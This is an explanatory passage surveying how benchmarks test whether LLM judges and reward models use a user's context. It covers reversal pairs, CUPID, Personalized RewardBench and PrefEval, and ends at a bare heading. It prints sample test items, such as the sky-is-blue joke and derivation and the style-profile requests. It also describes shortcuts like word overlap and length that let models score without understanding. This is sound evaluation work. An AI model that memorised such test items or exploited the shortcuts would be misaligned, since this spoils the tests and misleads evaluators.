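In the item about armed robbery, some requests come close to naming the style. One is for "a precise, objective definition", although "objective" is a style level and the instructions forbade such labels. Another is for "just the basics, no legal jargon". A request can also cover more than its answer does, because the answer was written before the request. For example, the request for a detailed legal analysis includes the methods that robbers typically use, which the matching answer barely covers.

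| | RPR | RMGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 11,167 pairs of answers | 1,097 sets of four answers |
| Place of the context | Separate from an unchanged prompt | Inside a rewritten request |
| Difference between answers | Can include the content | Mainly style |
| Writers | GPT-4 Turbo | Seven models |
| Filters | GPT-4 Turbo | Two other models, with a third for disagreements |
| Human check | 97% and 95% agreement, on 100 comparisons each | Inspection of 20%, with no agreement rate |

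RPR's prompt stays the same, so a researcher can delete the context and rerun the test as a control. The closest equivalent in RMGAP is to restore the original short prompt, which changes the question as well as the context. But RMGAP is closer to ordinary use, because people often explain their situation in the request itself. It also requires a model to choose between styles, while a model can solve the pineapple item by picking the right topic.

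### The sky item, built both ways

The question "Why is the sky blue?" has a correct answer, so RPR's first step would probably remove it. The prompt "Write a few lines about why the sky is blue" can be answered with either a silly cause or a derivation from scattering, and these can be the two criteria, as in the earlier coding.

A first draft of the party scenario might be "A father wants a silly answer for his daughter's birthday", with a one-line joke set against a full page of physics. This draft should be rejected because the word "silly" comes straight from the criterion, and because a judge could pass just by giving the short text to the child and the long one to the student. A better version follows.

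| Scenario | Better answer |
|---|---|
| A father is making cards for his daughter's seventh birthday. Each guest will draw one and read it aloud before the cake. | Somebody once ordered far too much blue paint. They filled the shed with it, then the bath, and the cat went blue up to the knees. So they borrowed a very long ladder and painted the sky. They painted the ladder as well, and nobody has been able to find it since. |
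| A student has a physics exam tomorrow. She lost four marks on this question in the mock. | Air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength λ of visible light, so they scatter it in proportion to 1/λ⁴. Light at 450 nm scatters (700/450)⁴ ≈ 5.9 times as strongly as light at 700 nm. Violet scatters even more, but the eye responds to the whole mixture as it would to blue mixed with white. |

Both answers are a little over 50 words, and neither scenario shares a word with its answer that would reveal the label. Someone other than the writer should still check the labels, since a parent might prefer a true fact on the card.

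RMGAP's method can use the original question but not the joke, because all four answers must agree in meaning, and the blue paint explanation would contradict the three answers that explain scattering. The replacement has to be casual but true, such as "Sunlight bounces around in the air, and the blue part bounces most." The four profiles and requests below might suit these answers.

| Style profile | Request |
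|---|---|
| Casual, terse, layman, balanced, loose | My son just asked why the sky's blue and the lights are about to change. What do I tell him? |
| Formal, detailed, technical, objective, well-structured | I have a physics exam tomorrow and lost four marks in the mock on why the sky is blue. What should I have written? |
| Highly formal, terse, accessible, strictly objective, organized | The museum panel has room for one sentence on why the sky is blue. What should we print? |
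| Informal, verbose, layman, highly subjective, well-structured | I host a bedtime podcast, and tonight I spend half an hour wondering aloud why the sky is blue. Can you write it? |

The closest profiles are 8 levels apart, which is the minimum. A draft of the first request such as "Tell me casually and very briefly why the sky is blue" would break the rule against style labels, so the test builder should reject it. RMGAP's own filter might accept it, because its reviewers give high scores to requests that steer strongly towards the intended answer.

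### Faults and how to find them

If the context names the answer, a model can pick it by matching words. To detect this, a researcher can write a program that picks whichever answer shares more words with the context. If the program scores well above 50%, a model can solve many of the items without understanding them. *PairPref* uses programs to screen for repeated wording and explicit cues before any model verifies the items.

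Another check is to remove one part of the context at a time. In *PairPref*, the context consists of a stored preference and a situation. When the researchers removed the preference, five models still picked the reply that followed it 30% to 40% of the time in situations where the preference applied, compared with 2% to 3% where it did not. Some of this gap is legitimate, because a situation can rule out a reply by itself. A customer whose credit covers only the self-serve coffee can't order a hand-poured one, whatever they prefer. But the gap also means a model can get part of the score without using the preference.

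The overall no-context score may not reveal that one answer is plainly better than the other. A context-blind model scores 50% on a complete reversal pair even if one of the answers is gibberish, so the researcher has to look at which answer the models choose. For example, when *PairPref* removed the situation but kept the stored preference, five models picked the preference-following reply 83% to 90% of the time. They did so about equally often in both halves, so the difference between the halves was still close to zero, as it should be.

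A no-context score well away from 50% suggests a different problem. Either the test includes only one half of many pairs, for example because a filter dropped the harder half, or something in the answers reveals the label. Both problems can occur alongside a preference for one answer, which is why Preference Bench scores stay high without the criteria.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, describe a way to separate a criterion from general quality. One judge scores each answer on the criterion, and another scores its overall quality without knowing the criterion. If ΔA is the gap between two answers on the criterion and ΔB is the gap in overall quality, they calculate

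attribution ratio = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB),

and drop pairs with a ratio below 0.6. Suppose the criterion is the derivation from scattering, and the two answers are a good derivation and a careless one. If they score 8 and 6 on the criterion but 8 and 3 on overall quality, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. Most of the difference is in general quality, so the pair fails. If the derivation and the joke score 9 and 1 on the criterion and 8 and 7 overall, the ratio is 1.

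The method is for building training data, and it requires the chosen answer to be better overall as well. A reversal pair can't meet that condition under both criteria, so a test builder should instead look for pairs with large gaps on the two criteria and a small gap in overall quality. The two judges are the same model with different instructions, so they may share biases.

A gap in overall quality is sometimes acceptable. Most people who ask why the sky is blue want an explanation, so a judge who sees no context will probably prefer the derivation even if the joke is excellent. To find out whether the joke is good enough, the researcher can show people the joke with the party scenario and ask whether they would accept it. In the human check of *PairPref*, both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20 of 400 situations. On such items, a model can only choose the less bad reply.

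Length is harder to exploit in reversal pairs than in ordinary comparisons. A model that always picks the longer answer scores 50%, because it picks the same answer in both contexts. Length helps a model only when it varies with something easy to spot in the context, for example when the shorter answer is always right for a child and the longer one for an exam. In RMGAP, terse answers average 528 tokens (words or parts of words) and verbose ones 1,117, so a model that recognises a request for detail can often succeed by picking the longest answer. That is reasonable when the user wants detail, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise formality or technical depth. A researcher can test for this shortcut by training a simple program on only the context and the answer lengths, then checking whether it beats 50% on new items. Researchers can prevent the shortcut by matching the lengths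 within each pair, or by making the exam answer the shorter one in half the items.

The easiest way to find criteria that nobody would hold is to show raters the prompt and the criterion, without the answers, and ask whether they or anyone they know would want such an answer. A criterion such as "Explains the colour of the sky in words that all begin with B" would make a clear reversal pair, but a model's success on it would be little evidence of how well the model serves real users.

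The opposite fault is using a criterion that everyone would share. *MiCRo* (2025), a paper on learning personal preferences, reprints some of RPR's criteria. One of them, for a prompt about designing a house layout in web code, is "clear and easy-to-follow instructions". Almost everyone wants clear instructions, so the answer that loses on this criterion is worse for nearly everyone. If nearly all raters accept a criterion, the pair may test general quality instead of a difference in taste.

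A criterion can also be reasonable in general but irrelevant to the prompt, like citing primary sources in a poem. To detect this, Wang and colleagues collect 20 answers to each prompt and separate those that meet the criterion from those that don't. They then compare the two groups' average overall quality scores from the judge that isn't shown the criterion. The difference between the averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, must be between 0.5 and 2. A smaller value suggests the criterion doesn't matter for that prompt, and a larger one often means the comparison is trivial.

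The same check can test scenarios if the judge sees the scenario but not the criterion. If funny answers score no higher when the judge is given the birthday-card scenario, either the scenario doesn't imply a wish for humour or the judge failed to infer it. Human raters can help determine which. If they don't expect a joke either, the scenario needs rewriting.

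## Building tests from a user's past conversations

In a reversal pair, the context comes with the prompt, but in ordinary use, much of the evidence about what someone wants is in their earlier conversations. People rarely state their preferences there, and instead complain about an answer and ask for a change. Suppose a mother writes science cards for her daughter's class and also tutors a boy for his physics exam. In one session, she complained that a card about rainbows would bore the children. In another, she complained that the boy would lose marks because his notes on sunsets had no formula. Now she asks for a card on why the sky is blue. To choose a card with a joke over one with a formula, a model has to find the session about the cards, infer her preference from the complaint, and ignore the tutoring.

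### CUPID

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 756 test items of this kind, built around 252 invented people. Each person has eight "context factors", such as a colleague, a telescope or a weekly class, and each factor has a preference that applies only when that factor is involved. For example, one researcher wants to emphasise classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen, after past disagreements, and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park, who recommends them. The aim was to use preferences that nobody could guess from common sense, but some are still fairly easy to guess. One chemistry teacher, for instance, wants animations for the regular class and fuller written explanations for the advanced one.

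Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up the people, their preferences and a series of 13 sessions for each person. Two other models then acted out the conversations, with GPT-4o as the user and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 10 against the preference for that session and gave feedback that hinted at what was missing. The researchers chose a weak model as the assistant so that the user would have to give more hints. Each conversation ended when a reply scored 10.

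Each test item contains eight of the earlier sessions, about 8,200 tokens in total, and a new request that mentions the factor but not the preference. The model being tested either states the preference or writes a reply that should satisfy it. There are 252 items of each type.

| Item type | What the eight sessions contain | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two about the current factor, six about others | Find the relevant sessions and infer the preference |
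| Contrastive | Two about the current factor, two about a similar factor with the opposite preference, four about others | Avoid borrowing the opposite preference |
| Changing | Two about the current factor with an old preference, two later ones with the opposite preference, four about others | Use the newer preference |

The contrastive items resemble reversal pairs, but each includes a request about only one of the two factors, so a model that relied on the right session by luck would pass. A tester could add the other request by asking, after the same history, for help with a paper for Dr. Chen and then with one for Dr. Park. Both requests would test whether the model can match a preference to its context. *PairPref* points out that whether a known preference should apply at all is a separate question.

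Two paid annotators checked that the user's messages in each series of sessions expressed every part of the preference and that the new request did not reveal it. A model had already picked out the relevant messages so that the annotators had less to read. The researchers then edited about 9% of the items by hand. Annotators rated the new requests an average of 4.08 out of 5 for realism, but they didn't rate the preferences themselves, some of which seem unusual, such as an amateur astronomer's wish to have every step of a photography session broken into micro-steps with checkpoints.

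### Scoring an inferred preference

A preference can have several parts, so a model's guess may be partly right. GPT-4o therefore splits the true preference and the guess into checklists. It gives each entry 1 if the other preference covers it fully, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all. Precision is the average score of the entries in the guess, and recall is the average score of the entries in the true preference.

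Suppose the mother wants cards that make a seven-year-old laugh, stay under 50 words and contain no numbers. The model guesses that she wants them funny, short, free of numbers, in rhyme and ending with a question. The true preference covers the first three guesses but not the last two:

precision = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 60%.

In the other direction, the guess covers the laughter and the ban on numbers, but "short" only partly covers "under 50 words":

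recall = (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 83%.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 70%. A model that lists every preference it can think of may get high recall, but its precision will fall.

GPT-4o's scores agreed well with the majority view of human annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.769, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators agreed less well with each other (0.467), so people often disagree about whether one statement covers another. Small differences between models' scores are probably not meaningful.

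### What CUPID found

Kim and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025. No model exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. These are the F1 scores, in percent, for five of them.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | All items | Relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
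| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 52.5 |

Eight of the ten models scored highest on the items with changing preferences, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. This is probably because models rely most on recent sessions. In these items, the newer preference comes after the old one, so the relevant sessions tend to be near the end. A model that simply followed the latest sessions would do well without detecting the change. A test builder could separate these two abilities by adding several unrelated sessions after the change and matching the position of the relevant sessions across item types.

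The last column shows the results after the researchers removed every session that didn't share the current preference. F1 rose by 18 to 30 points across the ten models, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right sessions. Even then, the best precision was just under 70%, so models still added details that the user had never implied. The researchers also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 took a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its 50. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40%, and in another 50% it relied on the request or common sense instead of the history.

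When models wrote replies, a GPT-4o judge scored how well each reply satisfied the user's true preference. The averages ranged from 4.8 to 7.7 out of 10, and rose to between 7.4 and 9.7 when the researchers told the models the preference. Most of the models could therefore write a suitable reply once they knew what the user wanted.

Across the ten models, average F1 and average reply score had a correlation of 0.764. Kim and colleagues suggest testing only inference, which is cheaper, as a proxy for writing. But with ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.94, and some models rank differently on the two tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth in inference but eighth in writing, while o3-mini came seventh in inference and third in writing. Inference scores may identify very weak models, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar ones.

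Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have had an advantage because a closely related model wrote most of the data. To check, the researchers used smaller datasets and varied which of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the data and which was tested. They found little sign that models did better on data from their own family.

No CUPID results appear to have been published for later models, so these scores don't describe the models of late 2026. Newer tests suggest the problem remains. In *ComPASS* (2026), access to earlier interactions raised the preference scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.11 to 0.16 points, to between 2.51 and 2.94. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, several weeks of daily logs from each of 42 people, then had the models predict each person's answers to four-option questions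 about their preferences. The best model got 55.0% right.

### Personalized RewardBench

Researchers can also use a user's history to test whether a reward model or LLM judge picks the right answer for that user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted, along with each person's earlier posts. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric listing the points that user expects an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, both with access to the user's earlier posts. For the first answer, it was told to cover the points in the rubric. For the second, it was given the same points as things the user did not expect and told to avoid them. The first answer is always the correct choice.

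The main weakness is that a judge can often find the correct answer without knowing anything about the user. By default, the judges saw only the question and the two answers, because standard reward models aren't trained to use a person's past posts. Random guessing would score 50%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.4% on arts questions, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society, the best result in each domain. If general quality settled some items outright and the judge guessed at random on the rest, the lifestyle score would mean that quality settled about 52% of the items. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it was judging its own writing, but InternLM2, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, also did well, scoring 66% to 75%.

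Ma and colleagues say the answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but their human ratings suggest otherwise. These are the average ratings for society questions, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to meet the rubric | 4.99 | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Written to avoid it | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.30 | 1.49 |

The avoiding answers also scored lower on all three general qualities in the other two domains. Raters may have given them lower helpfulness scores because they knew the rubric, so the true gap in quality could be smaller. But the judges, who didn't know the rubric, favoured the same answers as the raters did.

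Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to overlap between personal rubrics and what nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice. The overlap is large in one of their examples, where a student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, and the preferred answer recommends an open conversation. Almost anyone would choose that answer, because the other discusses how to make the research more interesting and never says whether to tell the supervisor.

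Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing style alone could identify the type of answer. Simple programs given only common function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, were right 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above 50%. A second test, in which another model paraphrased every answer, gives better evidence. Paraphrasing changed the average accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so most of the signal is in the content. This doesn't show that the signal is specific to the user, because leaving out the point of the question is also a fault of content.

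When Gemini 3 Flash received the rubric as well as the user's posts, it scored 98% to 99%, more than 20 points above the best ordinary score. Ma and colleagues regard this gap as the personal part of the task. The gap is an upper limit on that part, because the rubric is close to an answer key, and a person's past posts may not contain enough information to work out what they want from a new question. The users also never chose between the answers, so near-perfect agreement with the rubric doesn't establish that they would have preferred the same ones.

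Adding the user's past posts to the judge's input made most judges less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used the posts to predict the rubric. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalised reward model, with and without a summary of the user. The summary improved 12 of 15 results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison is hard to interpret because, for two of the five kinds, the version without the summary still received other information about the user.

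A reversal design, which pairs users who ask the same question but need different answers, would fix the central weakness. A second student might ask the same question about being bored but have already told the supervisor, and now want to know how to change the project. The answer about the research would be better for that student, and a judge that knew nothing about either student would score 50% on the pair. Without such pairs, it is more useful to report how much accuracy improves when the judge learns about the user. A score of 78% with that information is only two points better than 76% without it. A further check, which the PersonaJudge study used, is to substitute another person's history.

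### Starting from real choices

PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, uses choices that people actually made. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They took the choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena), kept users with at least five comparisons, and used GPT-4o-mini to select requests where personal taste might matter. They then kept only the comparisons on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22.

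The last filter removes pairs in which one answer is obviously better. But it also removes cases where every judge prefers one answer and the user chose the other, which are some of the clearest signs of an unusual taste. The filter also helps explain why judges without information about the user scored close to chance. Three Llama models from 2024 were right 54% to 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 52% to 54% on PRISM. With prompts built from the user's earlier choices, the best results were 62% on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM.

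A reward model trained on everyone's votes did better still, at 68% to 71% on Chatbot Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM, although it had no information about the individual user. It had learned what each group of users tends to like. A test built from real choices therefore doesn't necessarily measure personal taste. To show that it captures personal taste, a personalised judge has to beat a model trained on the same crowd's votes, because it could beat random guessing or an untrained judge just by predicting what the crowd likes.

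### Varying the hint and the length of the history

CUPID's histories are short, and all of its preferences come through feedback. Two other benchmarks vary how clearly users express a preference and how much conversation separates it from the question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref, which uses invented users.

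| | PrefEval | RealPref |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 1,000, each expressed in three ways | 1,000 expressed in four ways, plus 300 that follow from them |
| Clear expression | A direct statement | A direct statement, or a plain mention during a longer conversation |
| Less direct expression | Accepting or rejecting suggestions, or a passing remark in a conversation about something else | Metaphor or emotion, or experiences described over several sessions |
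| Length of history | Up to about 100,000 tokens | About 2,000 to 247,000 tokens |

PrefEval avoids the weakness of Personalized RewardBench by asking questions whose usual answer conflicts with a preference the user has stated. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a typical answer would recommend jazz clubs. A model that ignores the preference will therefore usually fail. But the scores exaggerate how often models would disappoint people with more ordinary tastes.

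In 2024, most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed a plainly stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. But many could still retrieve the preference when a sentence reminded them to consider what the user preferred. On restaurant questions, this reminder raised the rate from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50% to 98% for OpenAI's o1-preview. After 300 turns, o1-preview with the reminder still followed the preference 98% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did so only 5% of the time. Running a test with and without a reminder can distinguish a model that doesn't use a preference without being reminded from one that can't retrieve it.

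Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed preferences less well as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and less well when users hinted at their preferences than when they stated them directly. Keeping the total at 142,000 tokens but moving most of the unrelated conversation to the end lowered its scores further. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did better with direct statements than with preferences expressed in any other way. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear decline as the hints became less direct, perhaps because it seldom used preferences in its answers even when users stated them. Stable scores on such a test can therefore mean that a model does well in every condition or that it does poorly in all of them.

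Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions about preferences without seeing the user's history. In RealPref, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of the four-option questions correctly without any history, when guessing would give 25%. Many preferences are dislikes, so the three wrong options all contain the disliked thing and the right one stands out. For a user who finds gym routines monotonous, three options are structured workouts and the fourth is a community dance. When the researchers asked about one option at a time, the same model scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests preferences that change over time, includes a similar check in which five models try each item without the full history.

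Each question must also be answerable with the user's history. Guo and colleagues took 200 of the questions with indirect hints and gave people the relevant conversations. These people answered 96% to 98% correctly, so the hints were clear enough, at least for someone who didn't have to search for them.

### Synthetic or real histories

The main advantage of synthetic histories is control. With histories like CUPID's, researchers can remove irrelevant sessions, add a contradictory one or reverse a preference halfway through, and know the right answer each time. With real conversations, they can remove sessions but can't make a person change their mind. Synthetic data also avoids exposing anyone's private conversations.

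However, synthetic users are unusually helpful. In CUPID, they keep giving feedback until the reply meets every part of the preference, then send a final positive message. Real people often accept a mediocre answer or give up. Kim and colleagues expect models to do much worse in realistic conditions. A model that fails on CUPID probably has a genuine weakness, but one that passes might still miss the weaker hints that real people give.

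Real histories contain those weaker hints, along with habits that a model might not invent. Zhang and colleagues argue for using real histories because simulated behaviour is less varied. Their 42 participants kept daily logs for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 questions about their preferences. The logs had gaps, so the researchers added synthetic events, which make up about half of the final records. Some of these events contain deliberate clues to the survey answers. Even when also given a vague summary of those answers, the best model scored only 73.2%. The remaining room for improvement depends on how often participants would give the same answers again.

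Records of real choices often don't include the user's reasons, as with the LMArena votes. Models may also have seen public data during training. Ryan and colleagues suggest this may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68% on their Chatbot Arena items without any information about the user. As in PRISM, people also seldom ask the same thing for two purposes.

A study could combine the strengths of both by collecting volunteers' real conversations over several months, then asking the volunteers to judge new pairs of answers. The mother would compare the joke and the derivation once for the class card and once for the boy's exam notes, and repeat both comparisons a week later. The history and the labels would be real, and the researcher would control the reversal. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and Ryan and colleagues noted in 2025 that academic researchers had no large collection of real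 long-term histories.

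## Scoring judges and reward models

A researcher can test whether an LLM judge or reward model uses the context by running it on the same answers several times and changing one thing at a time.

### Four runs and a repeat

For the sky item, the first run leaves out the context to show which answer the judge prefers by default. The second adds the party, which makes the joke the right choice. The third keeps the party but swaps the order of the two answers. The last replaces the party with the exam, which makes the derivation the right choice. If the context is a user's history, the last run instead reverses which answers the user chose.

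Swapping the order of the answers is an important check for any judge that sees both at once. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. Another common measure is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50%. Among the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. But this measure can miss order effects that cancel out. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders for a third of pairs, and the second in both orders for another third, would score zero even though two thirds of its verdicts depend on the order.

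Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, a verdict that changes with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other, so accuracy on such pairs averages 50% across the two orders. A judge that ignores the context also averages 50%. Ma and colleagues shuffled the answers at random, which stops a position bias from raising or lowering the average but can't show that the bias exists. *J1* (2025) uses a stricter rule that accepts a verdict only if it is right in both orders. The researcher should also keep the order the same when switching from the party to the exam. If a program shuffles the answers separately for each context, a judge that always picks the first answer will get both contexts right in a quarter of pairs.

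A fifth run repeats one of the others without changing anything. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three LLM judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, the most reliable judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. As with human raters, any effect of reversing the context has to be compared with how much verdicts vary between identical runs. Switching off the randomness makes repeats agree but doesn't make the judge more accurate. When Qwen3-32B checked summaries for factual errors, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound summaries) was 79.2% with the randomness off, 79.4% for an average single run with it on, and 80.6% for the majority verdict of three runs.

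### Five measures and their chance levels

| Measure | What it counts | Fixed ranking | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Comparisons in which the right answer wins | 50% | 50% |
| Both contexts right | Reversal pairs in which the right answer wins each time | 0% | 25% |
| Best-of-four accuracy | Requests for which the right answer beats all three others | 25% | 25% |
| Consistency under paraphrase | Requests for which three wordings give the same ranking of four answers | 100% | 0.17% |
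| Flip rate | Initially correct choices that change when the context reverses | 0% | 50% |

A perfect judge scores 100% on all five, and the chance levels assume that the judge never ties. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways, so the second and third rankings each have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first. The chance that both match is 1 in 576, or 0.17%.

High agreement can arise by chance when one verdict is much more common than the others. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, two raters who each independently give the same label 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

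Multiplying a judge's accuracy by its flip rate gives the share of pairs it gets right in both contexts. If a judge is right 80% of the time, and 75% of those correct choices change when the context reverses, it gets both contexts right in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of pairs.

### Why accuracy misleads

Let R be the share of reversal pairs that a judge gets right in both contexts, W the share it gets wrong in both, and S the share it gets right in only one. The three add up to 1. A pair in S contributes one correct choice out of two, so the accuracy A is

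A = R + S/2.

Replacing S with 1 − R − W gives A = (1 + R − W)/2, and therefore

R − W = 2A − 1.

Accuracy determines only the difference between the share of pairs in which a model gets both contexts right and the share in which it gets both wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was right 74.8% of the time on RPR's scenarios in 2024, so the difference is 49.6 percentage points. If it never got both contexts wrong, it got both right in 49.6% of pairs and made the same choice in both contexts in the rest. If it never made the same choice in both contexts, it got both right in 74.8% of pairs and both wrong in 25.2%. If its mistakes in the two contexts were independent, it got both right in 0.748², or 56%, of pairs.

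The lower end seems more likely. To be wrong in both contexts, a judge has to pick the derivation for the party and the joke for the exam. A judge that merely gives the context too little weight never does this. The published results can't confirm this, because Pitis and colleagues report only accuracy. They also appear to have tested one context per pair, so the calculation assumes that the untested contexts were equally hard.

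*PairPref* reports how often a model gets both situations in a pair right. Its eight models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, did so in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when choosing among four replies. The benchmark also has a selectivity score, which is the share of cases in which a model follows the stored preference when it applies minus the share in which it follows it when it doesn't. A model that always or never follows the preference scores zero. With only two replies, selectivity would equal 2A − 1, where A is accuracy. Seven of the models scored between 51 and 65 points, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 76% to 82%. These accuracies would make the models look considerably better than the whole-pair results do.

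### RPR in 2024

All the models that Pitis and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. Without context, every model's accuracy was close to 50%. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 85% with a criterion, 75% with a scenario and 71% with a user profile. These are the results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | Profile |
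|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 72.6 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| The same model after training on RPR | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |

The "Instruct" models have extra training in following instructions, and this training mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model beat the plain 70-billion-parameter one on all three kinds of context. It was the only one of the nine models that did at least as well with profiles as with scenarios.

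The profile scores are not quite comparable with the others. The labels for the five invented users don't form reversal pairs, so a fixed ranking doesn't score 50% for each user. Without any context, the RPR-trained model matched one user's labels 78% of the time and another's only 31%. GPT-4 Turbo also matched only 73.8% of the labels it had produced itself. Some of the drop from scenarios to profiles may therefore come from unstable labels rather than a failure to understand the profile.

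### Asking a judge to prefer bad answers

In reversal pairs both answers are good, so the context has to overcome only a mild default preference. Pitis and colleagues also tested a criterion that goes against quality. They told the judges that they were looking for bad examples, added "You should give poor responses higher ratings", and had the judges rate ordinary comparisons from Preference Bench and Chatbot Arena. A judge that follows this instruction should mostly pick the answer the dataset marks as worse.

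Many models still picked the better answer when told to prefer bad ones. On Preference Bench, Llama 3 Instruct 8B picked the better answer 88.3% of the time without a criterion and 86.5% of the time with this instruction. For the plain 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 80.0% and 80.1%. On Chatbot Arena, seven of the nine models given the instruction still picked the better answer more than half the time. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction much better, but it still picked the better answer in 30.9% of the Preference Bench comparisons, compared with about 15% if it had exactly reversed its usual ranking.

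Another instruction said that the answer should be nonsensical and the rating random, so a judge following it should pick the better answer 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo came within a percentage point of that on both datasets. On Preference Bench, Prometheus-2, a model built for judging by criteria, picked the better answer 87.6% of the time, and the larger Llama 3 Instruct model picked it 28.9% of the time. The Llama result may not be a failure, since a judge that favours the worse answer is following the part of the instruction that asks for nonsense.

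A judge can fail this test and still be useful. The request for bad answers hardly changed Llama 3 Instruct 8B's choices, yet the model was right 85% of the time with RPR's ordinary criteria. To follow the request for bad answers, a judge has to pick a much worse answer, whereas a user's wish for a joke instead of a derivation only decides between answers of fairly similar quality. The results therefore suggest that judges may fail when a user wants something that most people would call worse, such as an answer with no caveats at all.

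In a more recent test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, decide whether each answer to a medical question met a doctor's criterion. Then they reversed the meaning of the criterion and asked again. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases.

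Bagaria and colleagues assume that a reliable judge changes its verdict whenever the criterion is reversed, but an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If one criterion requires advice to see a doctor today and the other requires advice to wait a week, an answer that mentions neither fails both. A reversal pair avoids this problem because the judge has to choose the better of two answers in each context. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote Bagaria and colleagues' reversed criteria, and some of them may be faulty.

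The default preference also shows up in milder cases. Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of several sizes criteria that either agreed or conflicted with the votes of LMArena visitors. The models were consistently less accurate when the criteria conflicted with the votes, and the researchers suggest that training had built the crowd's tastes into them. Reporting accuracy separately for contexts that support and oppose a judge's default choice is therefore useful, since an average of 75% could come from 95% on the first and 55% on the second.

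### RMGAP in 2026

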